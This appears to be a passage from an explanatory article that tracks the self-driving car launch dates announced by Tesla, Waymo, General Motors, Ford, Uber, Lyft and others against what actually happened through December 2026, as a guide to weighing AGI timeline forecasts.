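# Self-driving car timeline promises by Tesla and other firms, and what they suggest about AGI dates

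## What counts as a self-driving car?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that senses its surroundings and drives without a person steering, braking or watching the road. Engineers have worked on such cars since the middle of the twentieth century. Since about 2012, Tesla, Google, General Motors, Ford, Uber and other companies have announced dates by which they would sell them or run them as taxis, and have missed most of those dates. Driverless taxis have since arrived, later than promised. By August 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was deploying them in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Nobody yet sells a car that can take its owner anywhere without someone watching the road.

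Sceptics cite these missed dates as a reason to discount the dates that several AI companies give for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The strength of that argument depends on how wrong the car forecasts were, which depends in turn on how "self-driving" is defined.

### The SAE levels

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued the industry's scale of driving automation in 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels differ in the role left to the human.

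At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise at all times. One example, from a chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022), is a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane while adaptive cruise control holds the distance to the car in front. The person behind the wheel still counts as driving, even with both feet off the pedals. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance package that the company now sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is also Level 2, though it can also make turns and stop at traffic lights. Level 2 systems can range from quite crude to very capable because the level depends on the human's duty to supervise.

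A Level 4 car drives with no human supervision, but only within set areas or conditions. The standard example is a Waymo robotaxi, a self-driving taxi whose passengers can sleep during the ride. Those limits can tighten suddenly. In November 2026, Waymo "temporarily restricted freeway operations", according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). The taxis were still Level 4, but they could use fewer roads.

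A Level 5 car could make any trip a person could drive, such as collecting a sleeping passenger in a Chicago snowstorm and taking them to a farm at the end of an unmapped track. No such car exists. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, advises journalists in his checklist *Questions to Ask About AV Announcements* that Level 5 "is not a credible claim". Level 3 cars drive themselves in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, but need a person ready to take over on request.

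A level on this scale describes what the developer designed the feature to do, regardless of how it performs on the road. *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements* (Smith, 2020) therefore separates an "aspirational" level from a "functional" one, using the low-speed shuttle bus as an example. Most shuttle developers intend their vehicles to run without a driver, so they correctly describe them as Level 4. But most also keep an employee on board who has to pay attention throughout, which makes the shuttle Level 2 in practice. A company can therefore correctly announce a Level 4 vehicle years before it is willing to run that vehicle without human supervision.

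### Who is watching the road

The distinction between supervised and unsupervised driving is more useful for judging a promise. Driving is unsupervised when nobody in the car is responsible for watching the road. Smith compares an airline captain who says he will use the autopilot with one who says he is getting off and the passengers will use it.

Companies are often unclear about what they count as self-driving. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether the total included supervised miles.

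A **safety monitor** is an employee who rides in a robotaxi and can stop it. Some sit in the driver's seat with a wheel and pedals, and the industry usually calls them safety drivers. Others sit in the passenger seat with a stop button. Smith argues that keeping a monitor on board, even one who never touches anything, generally means the developer is not yet confident that the car is safe enough alone. He found other explanations generally lacking in the United States. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area are at least a partial exception. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that California requires a safety driver there because Tesla does not want to give the state the data it demands from systems above Level 2. The monitor there reflects Tesla's choice not to share that data, though a company sure of its data would have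 less reason to withhold it.

A **geofence** is the mapped boundary within which a self-driving service operates. It is part of the operational design domain, the full list of conditions engineers built a feature for, including road types, speeds, weather and hours. Two services can both operate in Miami under very different limits. The Miami zone Tesla drew in 2026 covered mostly West Miami and a strip towards two neighbouring suburbs. In October, Lambert said Tesla's robotaxis in six metropolitan areas kept to low-speed routes and largely stayed off highways.

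**Remote assistance** is help from staff outside the car. If a robotaxi reaches a crash scene and cannot find a way past, a remote worker might give it permission to proceed, identify an object it could not classify, or suggest a path. In the most hands-on form, the worker steers and brakes over a video link, which is human driving from a distance. The 2021 revision of the SAE standard added terms for these remote roles (SAE International, 2021).

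Waymo told a US Senate inquiry that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, and that the agents advise the cars without directly controlling them, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars. If the whole fleet is out and each agent helps one car at a time, at least 97 per cent of the cars are driving without human help at any given moment. The ratio rules out constant remote supervision, but it doesn't show how often a car gets stuck and needs help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven firms, including Waymo and Tesla, and Markey (2026) told the US road-safety regulator that they refused to disclose the frequency of interventions.

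### Six promises under one name

Executives have used "self-driving", "autonomous" and "driverless" for at least six different achievements. They differ in difficulty by years.

| Promise | What would keep it | May a person still supervise? |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration drive | One car completes a chosen route | Yes, unless the company ruled it out |
| "Feature complete" software | The software attempts every part of ordinary driving | Yes |
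| Software safer than a human | Fewer crashes per mile than people have on similar roads | Depends on the wording |
| A driverless service in one city | Members of the public can ride with nobody in the car responsible for the road | No |
| A large fleet | Thousands of such cars across many cities | No |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars | An owner can read or sleep while the car drives | No |

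A demonstration is the easiest to deliver, because the company picks the route and the day and can retry after a failure. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States and steered itself for 98.2 per cent of the way, while researchers worked the throttle and brakes. It was more than twenty years before anyone could hail a driverless taxi.

Programmers call software "feature complete" when it has every planned function, even if many faults remain. Software that attempts left turns across traffic and gets one in a hundred wrong still counts as feature complete, though no one could safely sleep while it drives. A company can therefore keep a promise of "feature complete" software while its product stays at Level 2.

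Safety claims need data that take a long time to collect. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By a standard statistical rule, if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its death rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than 3/*n* per mile. A fleet would therefore need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven just over 200 million miles in total by August 2026, according to Kothari. Minor crashes are far more common, so a company can compare those sooner. Any such comparison has to cover similar roads and conditions, because a fleet that avoids highways and bad weather faces different risks from the average motorist. If a person was supervising the car, the crash rate measures the software and the person together, so it is weak evidence of how safe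 the software would be alone.

Expanding from one city to a large fleet depends partly on money, because a taxi with a safety monitor on board still needs one employee per car and so saves nothing on labour. Smith suggests asking whether a company has fewer people monitoring than it has cars on the road. A forecast of "robotaxis next year" also leaves the size of the fleet unclear. Tesla began in 2025 with 10 to 12 robotaxis and had more than 1,300 by December 2026, according to a crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites.

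Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars is the hardest of the six, at least as most buyers would understand it. Owners want to go wherever they like, in cars the manufacturer may not have seen for years, while a taxi company chooses where its cars go and inspects them. But even this promise can be read narrowly. In October 2026 Tesla set a new date for it, the second quarter of 2027. Lambert reported that the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described this as owners adding their vehicles to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, so that the cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate.

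### One promise, two verdicts

Tesla's taxi service in Austin, Texas, shows how much depends on the definition of "self-driving". On 29 January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors to expect "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving" in Austin that June (Mathews, 2025). He also said the cars would be "in the wild with no one in them" (IoT World Today, *Tesla Self-Driving Taxis Launching in Austin in June*).

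Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin on 22 June 2025. Passengers paid, and the software drove with the driver's seat empty. Fortune (2025) reported that a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat on every ride, that the cars stayed within part of southern Austin, and that most of the riders were invited Tesla enthusiasts. The employee had "emergency stop" and "pull over" commands within easy reach, according to Wccftech. If the promise was a robotaxi service in one city with nobody at the wheel, Tesla kept it in the month it had named. But Musk's words were "no one in the car", and by that standard Tesla broke the promise.

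A person whose task is to stop the car when something goes wrong is supervising it, even if that person cannot steer. A defender of Tesla could fairly say that the monitor was a precaution and that the software was doing a driver's whole job, but this does not make the forecast correct. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August 2026, and even then *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported it tentatively. The executive's forecast was therefore either on time or, for the fleet as a whole, about fourteen months late, depending on whether monitored cars count. Meanwhile, the Teslas that customers already owned still needed a supervising driver, so anyone who had taken "full self-driving" to mean their own car had received nothing new.

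### Why hopes were high from 2012 to 2016

Predictions of self-driving cars are much older than Tesla. Norman Bel Geddes, who designed General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, expected automated highways by 1960. Smith observes that for some seventy years, forecasts always put self-driving cars two decades away. In the early 2010s, some real progress supported a shorter forecast of about five years, but when Smith was writing in 2020, the forecast was still about five years.

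Much of that progress began with races run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard. The best entry got just over seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base laid out as a town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among human drivers and one another. Six teams finished. In under four years, the best vehicles had gone from failing in an empty desert to handling junctions, though only on a closed site with no pedestrians.

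Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project in 2009. By August 2012 its test cars had driven more than 300,000 miles, and the company reported no crashes while the computer was in control. In 2014 it showed a small two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in one through ordinary traffic in Austin. The big mileage totals came from cars supervised by trained staff at the wheel, and Mahan's trip was a demonstration on streets that Google knew well. Still, outsiders could now see cars doing things in traffic that had recently been impossible.

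The third reason for optimism came from image recognition. Google's cars relied on detailed maps and on lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects and at the time cost tens of thousands of dollars. Cameras were cheap, but software was poor at identifying what they showed. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. By 2015 the winning network's error was below 4 per cent, slightly better than a trained person's score on the same test. Since these networks improved with more examples, a carmaker could hope to solve the recognition problem by collecting more footage from the road. However, the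 contest used still photographs and did not test whether a program could predict what a pedestrian would do next.

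## What did Tesla promise, and what happened?

Elon Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since 2013, mostly in interviews and on Tesla's quarterly earnings calls. He has missed nearly all of them. In January 2026, Tesla did begin carrying passengers in a few Austin cars with no employee on board, and by early December it ran such taxis in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Owners still have to supervise their own Teslas.

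Each claim in the tables below is judged by its exact wording. "Missed" means the thing Musk described did not exist on the date he gave, even if Tesla later released something similar.

### The forecasts of 2013 to 2024

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Teslas will drive 90 per cent of their miles autonomously within three years | 2016 | Missed |
| June 2014 | A Tesla will go from highway on-ramp to exit, with nobody touching the controls, in under a year | Mid-2015 | Missed |
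| October 2014 | Next year's car will probably do 90 per cent of miles "on auto", and highways for certain | 2015 | Partly met: Autopilot steered on highways from October 2015, under supervision |
| October 2014 | Owners will sleep while the car takes them to their destination | 2023 | Missed |
| October 2015 | The technology for full autonomy will be ready in about three years | 2018 | Missed |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed |
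| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in under two years, plus at least one more for regulators | 2018, or 2019 with approval | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Spring 2017 | Drivers will be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | 2019 | Missed |
| February 2018 | The coast-to-coast drive will happen in three to six months | August 2018 | Missed |
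| February 2019 | Full Self-Driving will be "feature complete" this year | End of 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Missed: there were none |
| July 2020 | The basic functionality for Level 5 will be complete | End of 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | The car will drive itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Missed |
| April 2022 | Cameras and neural networks will match or beat human ability at driving | End of 2022 | Missed |
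| August 2022 | Tesla aims for a wide US release of self-driving | End of 2022 | Partly met: every US buyer had the software by November, and had to supervise it |
| July 2023 | Tesla will reach Level 4 or 5 and be "better than human" | End of 2023 | Missed |
| January 2024 | Other carmakers will probably realise that they should license the software | End of 2024 | Missed: no carmaker took a licence |

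Musk's early forecasts quickly became more optimistic. In October 2014 he said a car its owner could sleep in was nine years away. A year later, as Tesla released Autopilot, its system for keeping a car in lane on highways, he said full autonomy was about three years off, and by that December he said two. The nine-year forecast was the most cautious he ever gave, but it was wrong too, because every Tesla on sale at the end of 2023 was still Level 2. Musk also understood why the last part of the problem was hard. In the spring of 2017 he explained that a car that crashed once in a thousand trips would not be good enough to sleep in, but he still expected to solve that in two years.

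The drive from Los Angeles to New York should have been the easiest promise to keep, since it was only a demonstration. Musk announced it in October 2016, when Tesla also said that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The car was to leave a house in Los Angeles, drop its passenger in Times Square and park itself, without anyone touching the controls or the charging plug. The following April he narrowed the date to November or December 2017, and in February 2018 he asked for six more months "at the outside". Tesla never made the trip. At the end of 2025, eight years after the 2017 deadline, a customer named David Moss reported crossing the country without having to take over from the software, though he supervised from the driver's seat throughout and plugged in the charger himself.

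Musk was at his most certain in 2019. In February he said that the software would be feature complete within the year, and added, "That is not a question mark." In April he told investors that Tesla would finish the features by the end of 2019, that drivers could stop paying attention by the second quarter of 2020, and that over a million robotaxis would be on the road that year. He was counting cars that customers already owned or soon would, which a software update was to turn into taxis. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so the vehicles existed, but the software wasn't ready and none of them became robotaxis that year.

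In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of owners "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", which steered on city streets as well as highways. On the loosest reading of "feature complete", Tesla was about ten months late for those owners. But Musk had said the car would find its owner in a parking lot and finish the journey without an intervention, which the beta could not reliably do. He had also promised the basics of Level 5 by that December, and the beta was far from Level 5 because the driver had to watch the road at all times.

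From 2021 to 2023, Musk made nearly the same forecast each year, that Tesla would match or beat a human driver by December. He was "highly confident" in January 2021, but in July 2023 he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. In support of the claim, Tesla can cite its own figures of one major crash per 5.3 million miles on Full Self-Driving, against one per 660,000 miles of typical US driving, according to Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant*. Researchers dispute the comparison, and the Full Self-Driving cars had a driver supervising them, whereas Musk had forecast that they would drive themselves.

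In those years, Tesla came closest to success with the wide release of its self-driving software in 2022. Musk wanted the software in general use in the United States by the end of the year, and in November Tesla opened the beta to every North American owner who had paid for the package. Tesla delivered the software on time, but it was still a Level 2 system. In 2024 the company added "Supervised" to the software's name.

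### The forecasts since October 2024

In October 2024 Musk shifted his promises from customers' cars to a taxi service that Tesla would run itself, starting in Texas and California. Tesla had just unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to eventually build 2 to 4 million of them a year. He called these figures "just my best guesses". Most of the new deadlines were no more than about a year away.

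| Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving will start in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Missed: Texas followed in January 2026, and California still has safety drivers |
| October 2024 | The Cybercab will be in production | 2026 | Met |
| January 2025 | A paid service will open in Austin with no one in the car | June 2025 | Partly met: it opened on time, with a safety monitor in each car |
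| April 2025 | People will be able to sleep in their Teslas in many US cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas will drive fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | Still running, and out of reach |
| June 2025 | A new car will drive itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Met |
| July 2025 | Autonomous taxis will serve half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
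| July 2025 | Owners will have unsupervised driving in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Owners will be able to add their cars to the taxi fleet | End of 2026 | Still running, but Tesla now says 2027 |
| October 2025 | Large parts of Austin will have no safety monitors, and the service will reach 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | The service will expand to seven more cities | First half of 2026 | Missed: two opened by June and three in July |
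| January 2026 | Cybercab production will start | April 2026 | Met, at a very slow rate |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars will operate in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | Still running, and out of reach |
| October 2026 | The first Cybercabs will go to private customers | End of 2026 | Still running |
| October 2026 | Customers' own cars will drive unsupervised inside Tesla's robotaxi zones | Second quarter of 2027 | Still running |

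The promises Tesla kept in full were about a single trip or the start of a production line. In June 2025, a Model Y drove about 15 miles from the factory to a buyer's apartment building with nobody inside and, according to Musk, no remote assistance. Tesla then put the ordinary supervised software back on the car, so the buyer could not repeat the trip.

The largest miss of 2025 was the claim that the service would reach half the US population. At the end of that year Tesla ran it only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car. Those two regions have about 9 million residents, under 3 per cent of the country, even counting people outside the service zones. Musk had lowered the target before then. VectorShift records that on the October 2025 call he expected to be in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of the year, with no safety monitors in at least large parts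 of Austin. He missed that target too, though the deadline was only ten weeks away.

Musk attached "subject to regulatory approval" to several of these forecasts. That condition might excuse a delay in California, although Tesla's refusal to share data contributed to that delay. It explains much less about the delays in Texas and Florida, where companies need far less paperwork to deploy driverless cars.

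### How the safety monitors left

Tesla removed its monitors in stages, so the Austin service did not become driverless on a single date. In January 2026 Tesla began running a few Austin cars with no employee inside, seven months after the date Musk had given for "no one in the car". Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) records that unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston that April. Miami followed on 3 July, and Orlando and Tampa on 21 July. In August, Bonk tentatively reported that the whole Austin fleet might be running without monitors.

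Tesla employees supervised most of the early robotaxi service. By the results call of 22 July 2026, according to CTV News, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, with an employee on board for all but 380,000 of them, or about 85 per cent of the distance.

Tesla's expansion to new cities also ran late. In January 2026, the company told investors it would add seven in the first half of the year. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) shows that Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa were open by late July, while Phoenix and Las Vegas had "preparations underway". Neither of those two had opened by early December, but Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November.

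### A more guarded tone in July 2026

On the July 2026 call, Musk and his executives "struck a more guarded tone" as analysts asked about the slow rollout, The Standard reported. A year earlier, Musk had said that the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". In the transcript of the 2026 call published by AllMind, he said that a single injury would make headlines worldwide and that regulators would "immediately clamp down". He said the company wanted to expand as fast as it could without injuring people or, ideally, pets.

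This differed from his explanation since 2016, which was that self-driving was basically solved and regulators would hold it up. If Tesla itself was holding cars back for fear of injuring someone, it did not yet trust them enough to put large numbers on the road. That caution is sensible for a taxi service, but the same concern had applied to every earlier forecast.

The executives were not cautious about everything. Elluswamy, the head of AI, called the growth so far "literally exponential" and said the unsupervised cars had had "zero notable incidents", according to Smart Cities Dive. Musk put the growth in miles driven at more than 10 per cent a week. At exactly 10 per cent, mileage would multiply about 140 times in a year. But the base was small. Waymo, by its own count, had driven 220 million miles without a driver at the wheel by March 2026, almost 600 times Tesla's unsupervised total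 in July. (Kothari's figure of just over 200 million for August must therefore be too low.)

### How many miles without supervision?

Published totals for Tesla's robotaxis range from 250,000 miles to 10 million. They mostly differ because they cover different dates and count different things.

| Up to | Miles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 250,000 | Austin cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but a monitor beside it |
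| End of June 2026 | About 2.4 million | All paid rides, supervised or not |
| 22 July 2026 | Over 380,000 | Rides with no monitor |
| End of September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | Unsupervised miles |
| October 2026 | Over 3.3 million | Unsupervised miles |
| December 2026 | Over 10 million | "Autonomous" miles, which Tesla did not define |

Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*, read the figure for the end of June off a chart in Tesla's second-quarter update. The update gives no separate unsupervised total.

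The best-supported recent figure is nearly 2 million miles, which Lambert reports from Tesla's third-quarter results. A Chinese report on the same results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), gives the same distance as nearly 3.2 million kilometres by the end of September. The larger figure of 3.3 million miles is compatible with this if Tesla was counting up to its results call on 21 October. The total grew by about 18 per cent a week between 22 July and the end of September, and three more weeks at that rate would take it from 2 million to 3.3 million.

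The December figure of 10 million miles is harder to interpret because it may include supervised miles. It lies close to the same growth curve, so all of the miles could be unsupervised. But if the total includes the roughly 2.1 million paid miles that Tesla's cars had covered under supervision by July, fewer than 8 million were unsupervised. Either way, the service grew faster in the second half of 2026 than the 10 per cent a week Musk mentioned in July.

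### Tesla's robotaxi service in December 2026

Tesla now runs unsupervised taxis in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. All eight services have operated around the clock since 12 November. Tesla also counts the San Francisco Bay Area as part of its robotaxi network, but the cars there have a safety driver and use the supervised software. In a footnote to its update, Tesla says this software "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

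Tesla's fleet grew quickly in the autumn. When the Cybercab began taking paying passengers in Austin on 3 September, Tesla had about 420 robotaxis in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs. On 10 November Tesla overtook Waymo on the state's register, with 1,302 vehicles to 1,297. By 4 December it had 1,958 on the register, of which 1,224 were Cybercabs and 734 were Model Ys. A registered car is allowed to operate without a driver but may be sitting in a depot. The crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites, just over 1,300 for Tesla's whole fleet, is probably closer to the number in use.

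Tesla's robotaxi coverage is thin in places. The company enlarged its Houston zone in October but had only 34 cars there, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*. The zone covers about 254 square miles, or more than seven per car. The Miami, Orlando and Tampa zones cover 59, 26 and 24 square miles.

The cars also avoid some roads that an ordinary taxi would use. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a passenger's trip in September to the Domain, a shopping district in Austin. It took seven times as long as it should have because the Cybercab could not use highways. This is one rider's account, but it matches the wider restriction to low-speed routes that Lambert described in October. Autopilot, by contrast, began on highways in 2015, where supervised steering is comparatively easy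 because there are no pedestrians or junctions. Without a driver to take over, however, a mistake at highway speed is far more dangerous than one on a slow street.

### The deadlines still running

Musk's forecasts for 2026 have 26 days left to come true. He did not say whether "a quarter and half of the United States" meant people, land or states, but Tesla is far short by any of these measures. It runs unsupervised cars in two of the fifty states. The metropolitan areas it serves have about 34 million residents, a tenth of the country's population, and many of those people live outside its zones. Musk also expected Tesla to be in "dozens of major cities", but it is in eight.

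His April 2025 forecast of millions of autonomous Teslas is even further from being met. Two million would be about a thousand times the number on the Texas register. Like his 2019 forecast, this one could come true only if a software update turned customers' cars into robotaxis.

Tesla might still deliver some Cybercabs to private buyers before the year ends, and a handful would be enough to meet this deadline. Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, said in October, "we're trying to get to customers by the end of this year". Musk then cautioned that these customers would be more or less beta testers and that Tesla would keep most of the cars. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, describes the first deliveries as a small pilot to study how private ownership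 would work.

Tesla has again delayed unsupervised driving in customers' cars, the promise that matters most to existing owners. In July 2025 Musk expected it by the end of that year, at least in some places. Particle.news reports that his next target was the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, with a release area by area. In October 2026 Elluswamy named the second quarter of 2027. The deadline had moved eighteen months in the fifteen months since Musk's July 2025 forecast, so owners faced a longer wait than before.

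Small shareholders had asked when unsupervised driving would reach customer cars, but Elluswamy's date applied only to cars that join the taxi fleet. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, reports that the first of these cars will be Model Ys running version 15 of the software. An owner in Chicago, where Tesla has no robotaxi zone, would gain nothing from this rollout.

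Even this narrower version is later than Musk predicted in July 2025, when he said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars in 2026. He admitted at the time that Tesla had not "thought hard" about the details (Fortune, 2025). Fifteen months later, Mehrotra found that Tesla still had not explained what owners would earn or who would insure the cars.

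## What did other companies promise, and what happened?

Tesla's competitors also missed nearly all the dates they announced from 2012 to 2021, most of which fell around 2020. Waymo, Baidu, Zoox and the trucking firm Aurora eventually ran services with nobody at the wheel, one to five years late. Uber, Lyft and Ford gave up without carrying any paying passengers that way, and General Motors gave up after it had started carrying them.

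The table judges each claim by its wording, as with Tesla's.

| Date | Firm | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Partly met: some Phoenix families rode from April 2017, with a safety driver |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models will be ready for sale | 2020 | Missed: Level 2 only |
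| March 2015 | Google | An 11-year-old boy will never need a driving licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
| July 2016 | BMW | Fully automated driving will be in series production | 2021 | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford | A high-volume Level 4 car will work as a taxi | 2021 | Missed |
| 2016 | Uber, internally | 75,000 self-driving cars, then driverless taxis in 13 cities | 2020 and 2022 | Missed: there were none |
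| September 2016 | Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| April 2017 | Baidu | Fully autonomous driving on highways and open city roads | End of 2020 | Missed: driverless paid rides began in August 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis will launch at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed: public driverless rides began in February 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | The public will hail cars with nobody at the wheel | End of 2018 | Missed: October 2020 |
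| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Missed: about 4,000 cars of all makes in October 2026 |
| July 2018 | Zoox | A driverless taxi service will open | 2020 | Missed: September 2025 |
| July 2021 | Aurora | Driverless trucks will haul freight commercially | End of 2023 | Missed: April 2025 |

### Google's early forecasts

In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on testing self-driving cars, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience the technology. eTeknix quoted him under the headline *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*, which went well beyond what he said, because a few passengers can experience a technology long before it fills the roads. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012)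 reported a more cautious forecast from the same event, that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade.

That ten-year forecast came true if it included taxi rides, because by 2022 Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix for two years. People who had expected to buy a driverless car still couldn't, though Brin did say that Google planned to work with the car industry and not build its own cars.

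Chris Urmson, who led the project, gave a more personal deadline in a TED talk in March 2015. His elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and Urmson said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. A year later, at a conference in Austin, he said the technology might take three years or thirty, depending on the place, and would reach easy roads in good weather first. This described what followed much better, but it was hardly specific enough to check.

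Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. Waymo made its most ambitious promises in 2018, when it agreed to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which it said could serve a million trips a day, and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. These figures were maximums, so Waymo broke no contract by buying far fewer, but they show the scale it was planning for.

Waymo also said that before the end of 2018, the public would be able to hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened its Phoenix service that December to a few hundred people who had already been testing it, and kept an employee at the wheel. Some testers began riding without an employee in 2019, and the general public could do so from October 2020. Tesla's 2025 launch in Austin also began with a limited group of riders and an employee in the car.

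### The carmakers' dates

As early as August 2013, Nissan said it would have several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020. The following July its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, set out the stages: driving in traffic jams by 2016, changing lanes on highways by 2018, and crossing city junctions without the driver's help by 2020. Nissan did release a highway system in 2016, and in 2019 a better one that let drivers in Japan take their hands off the wheel. It came closest to its traffic-jam and highway targets, where the car was easiest to supervise, but both systems were Level 2 and neither handled city junctions.

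BMW announced in July 2016, with the chipmaker Intel and the camera firm Mobileye, that it would bring fully automated driving into production by 2021. The iNEXT, the model it named as the basis for this, went on sale in 2021 as the iX, with only driver assistance. BMW's first Level 3 system came in 2024 and worked only on German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

In August 2016, Ford made an unusually clear promise that it would have Level 4 cars with no steering wheel or pedals operating in high volume in a taxi service in 2021. In April 2019 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, said that Ford had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, and a year later the company moved its launch to 2022.

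Some people disagreed with these dates at the time. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), Allyn-Feuer wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars would not be on the market or close to it by 2021. He was right about the carmakers, though by then Waymo was selling Level 4 rides through a small taxi service in Phoenix.

Ford had relied on Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up that it later owned jointly with Volkswagen. Argo began testing cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin in May 2022, but only its own employees rode in them. That October, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo, and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford moved engineers to driver-assistance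 features that it could sell sooner.

### Uber and Lyft

Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. He added that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. In September 2021, Lyft still relied almost entirely on human drivers, and the few self-driving cars on its app had safety drivers. By then, Lyft had sold its research unit, Level 5, to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million.

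Uber's forecast is more revealing because the company did not write it for the public. Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over stolen trade secrets, and court papers from the case included Uber's internal plans from 2016. Uber expected 75,000 self-driving cars by 2020 and driverless taxis in 13 cities by 2022. Firms can have reasons to exaggerate in public, but Uber's private plans were about as wrong as Lyft's blog post. A team can also exaggerate in internal plans to get its budget approved.

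In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped all its road tests for nine months and resumed them on a much smaller scale. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, in which it also invested $400 million. Uber now offers other firms' robotaxis through its app, including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta.

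### How Cruise collapsed

General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in 2019. In July 2019 Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, said the company would miss that date and gave no new one. In October 2021 General Motors forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Members of the public in San Francisco began riding in Cruise's cars with nobody else in the car in February 2022, and began paying for their rides that June.

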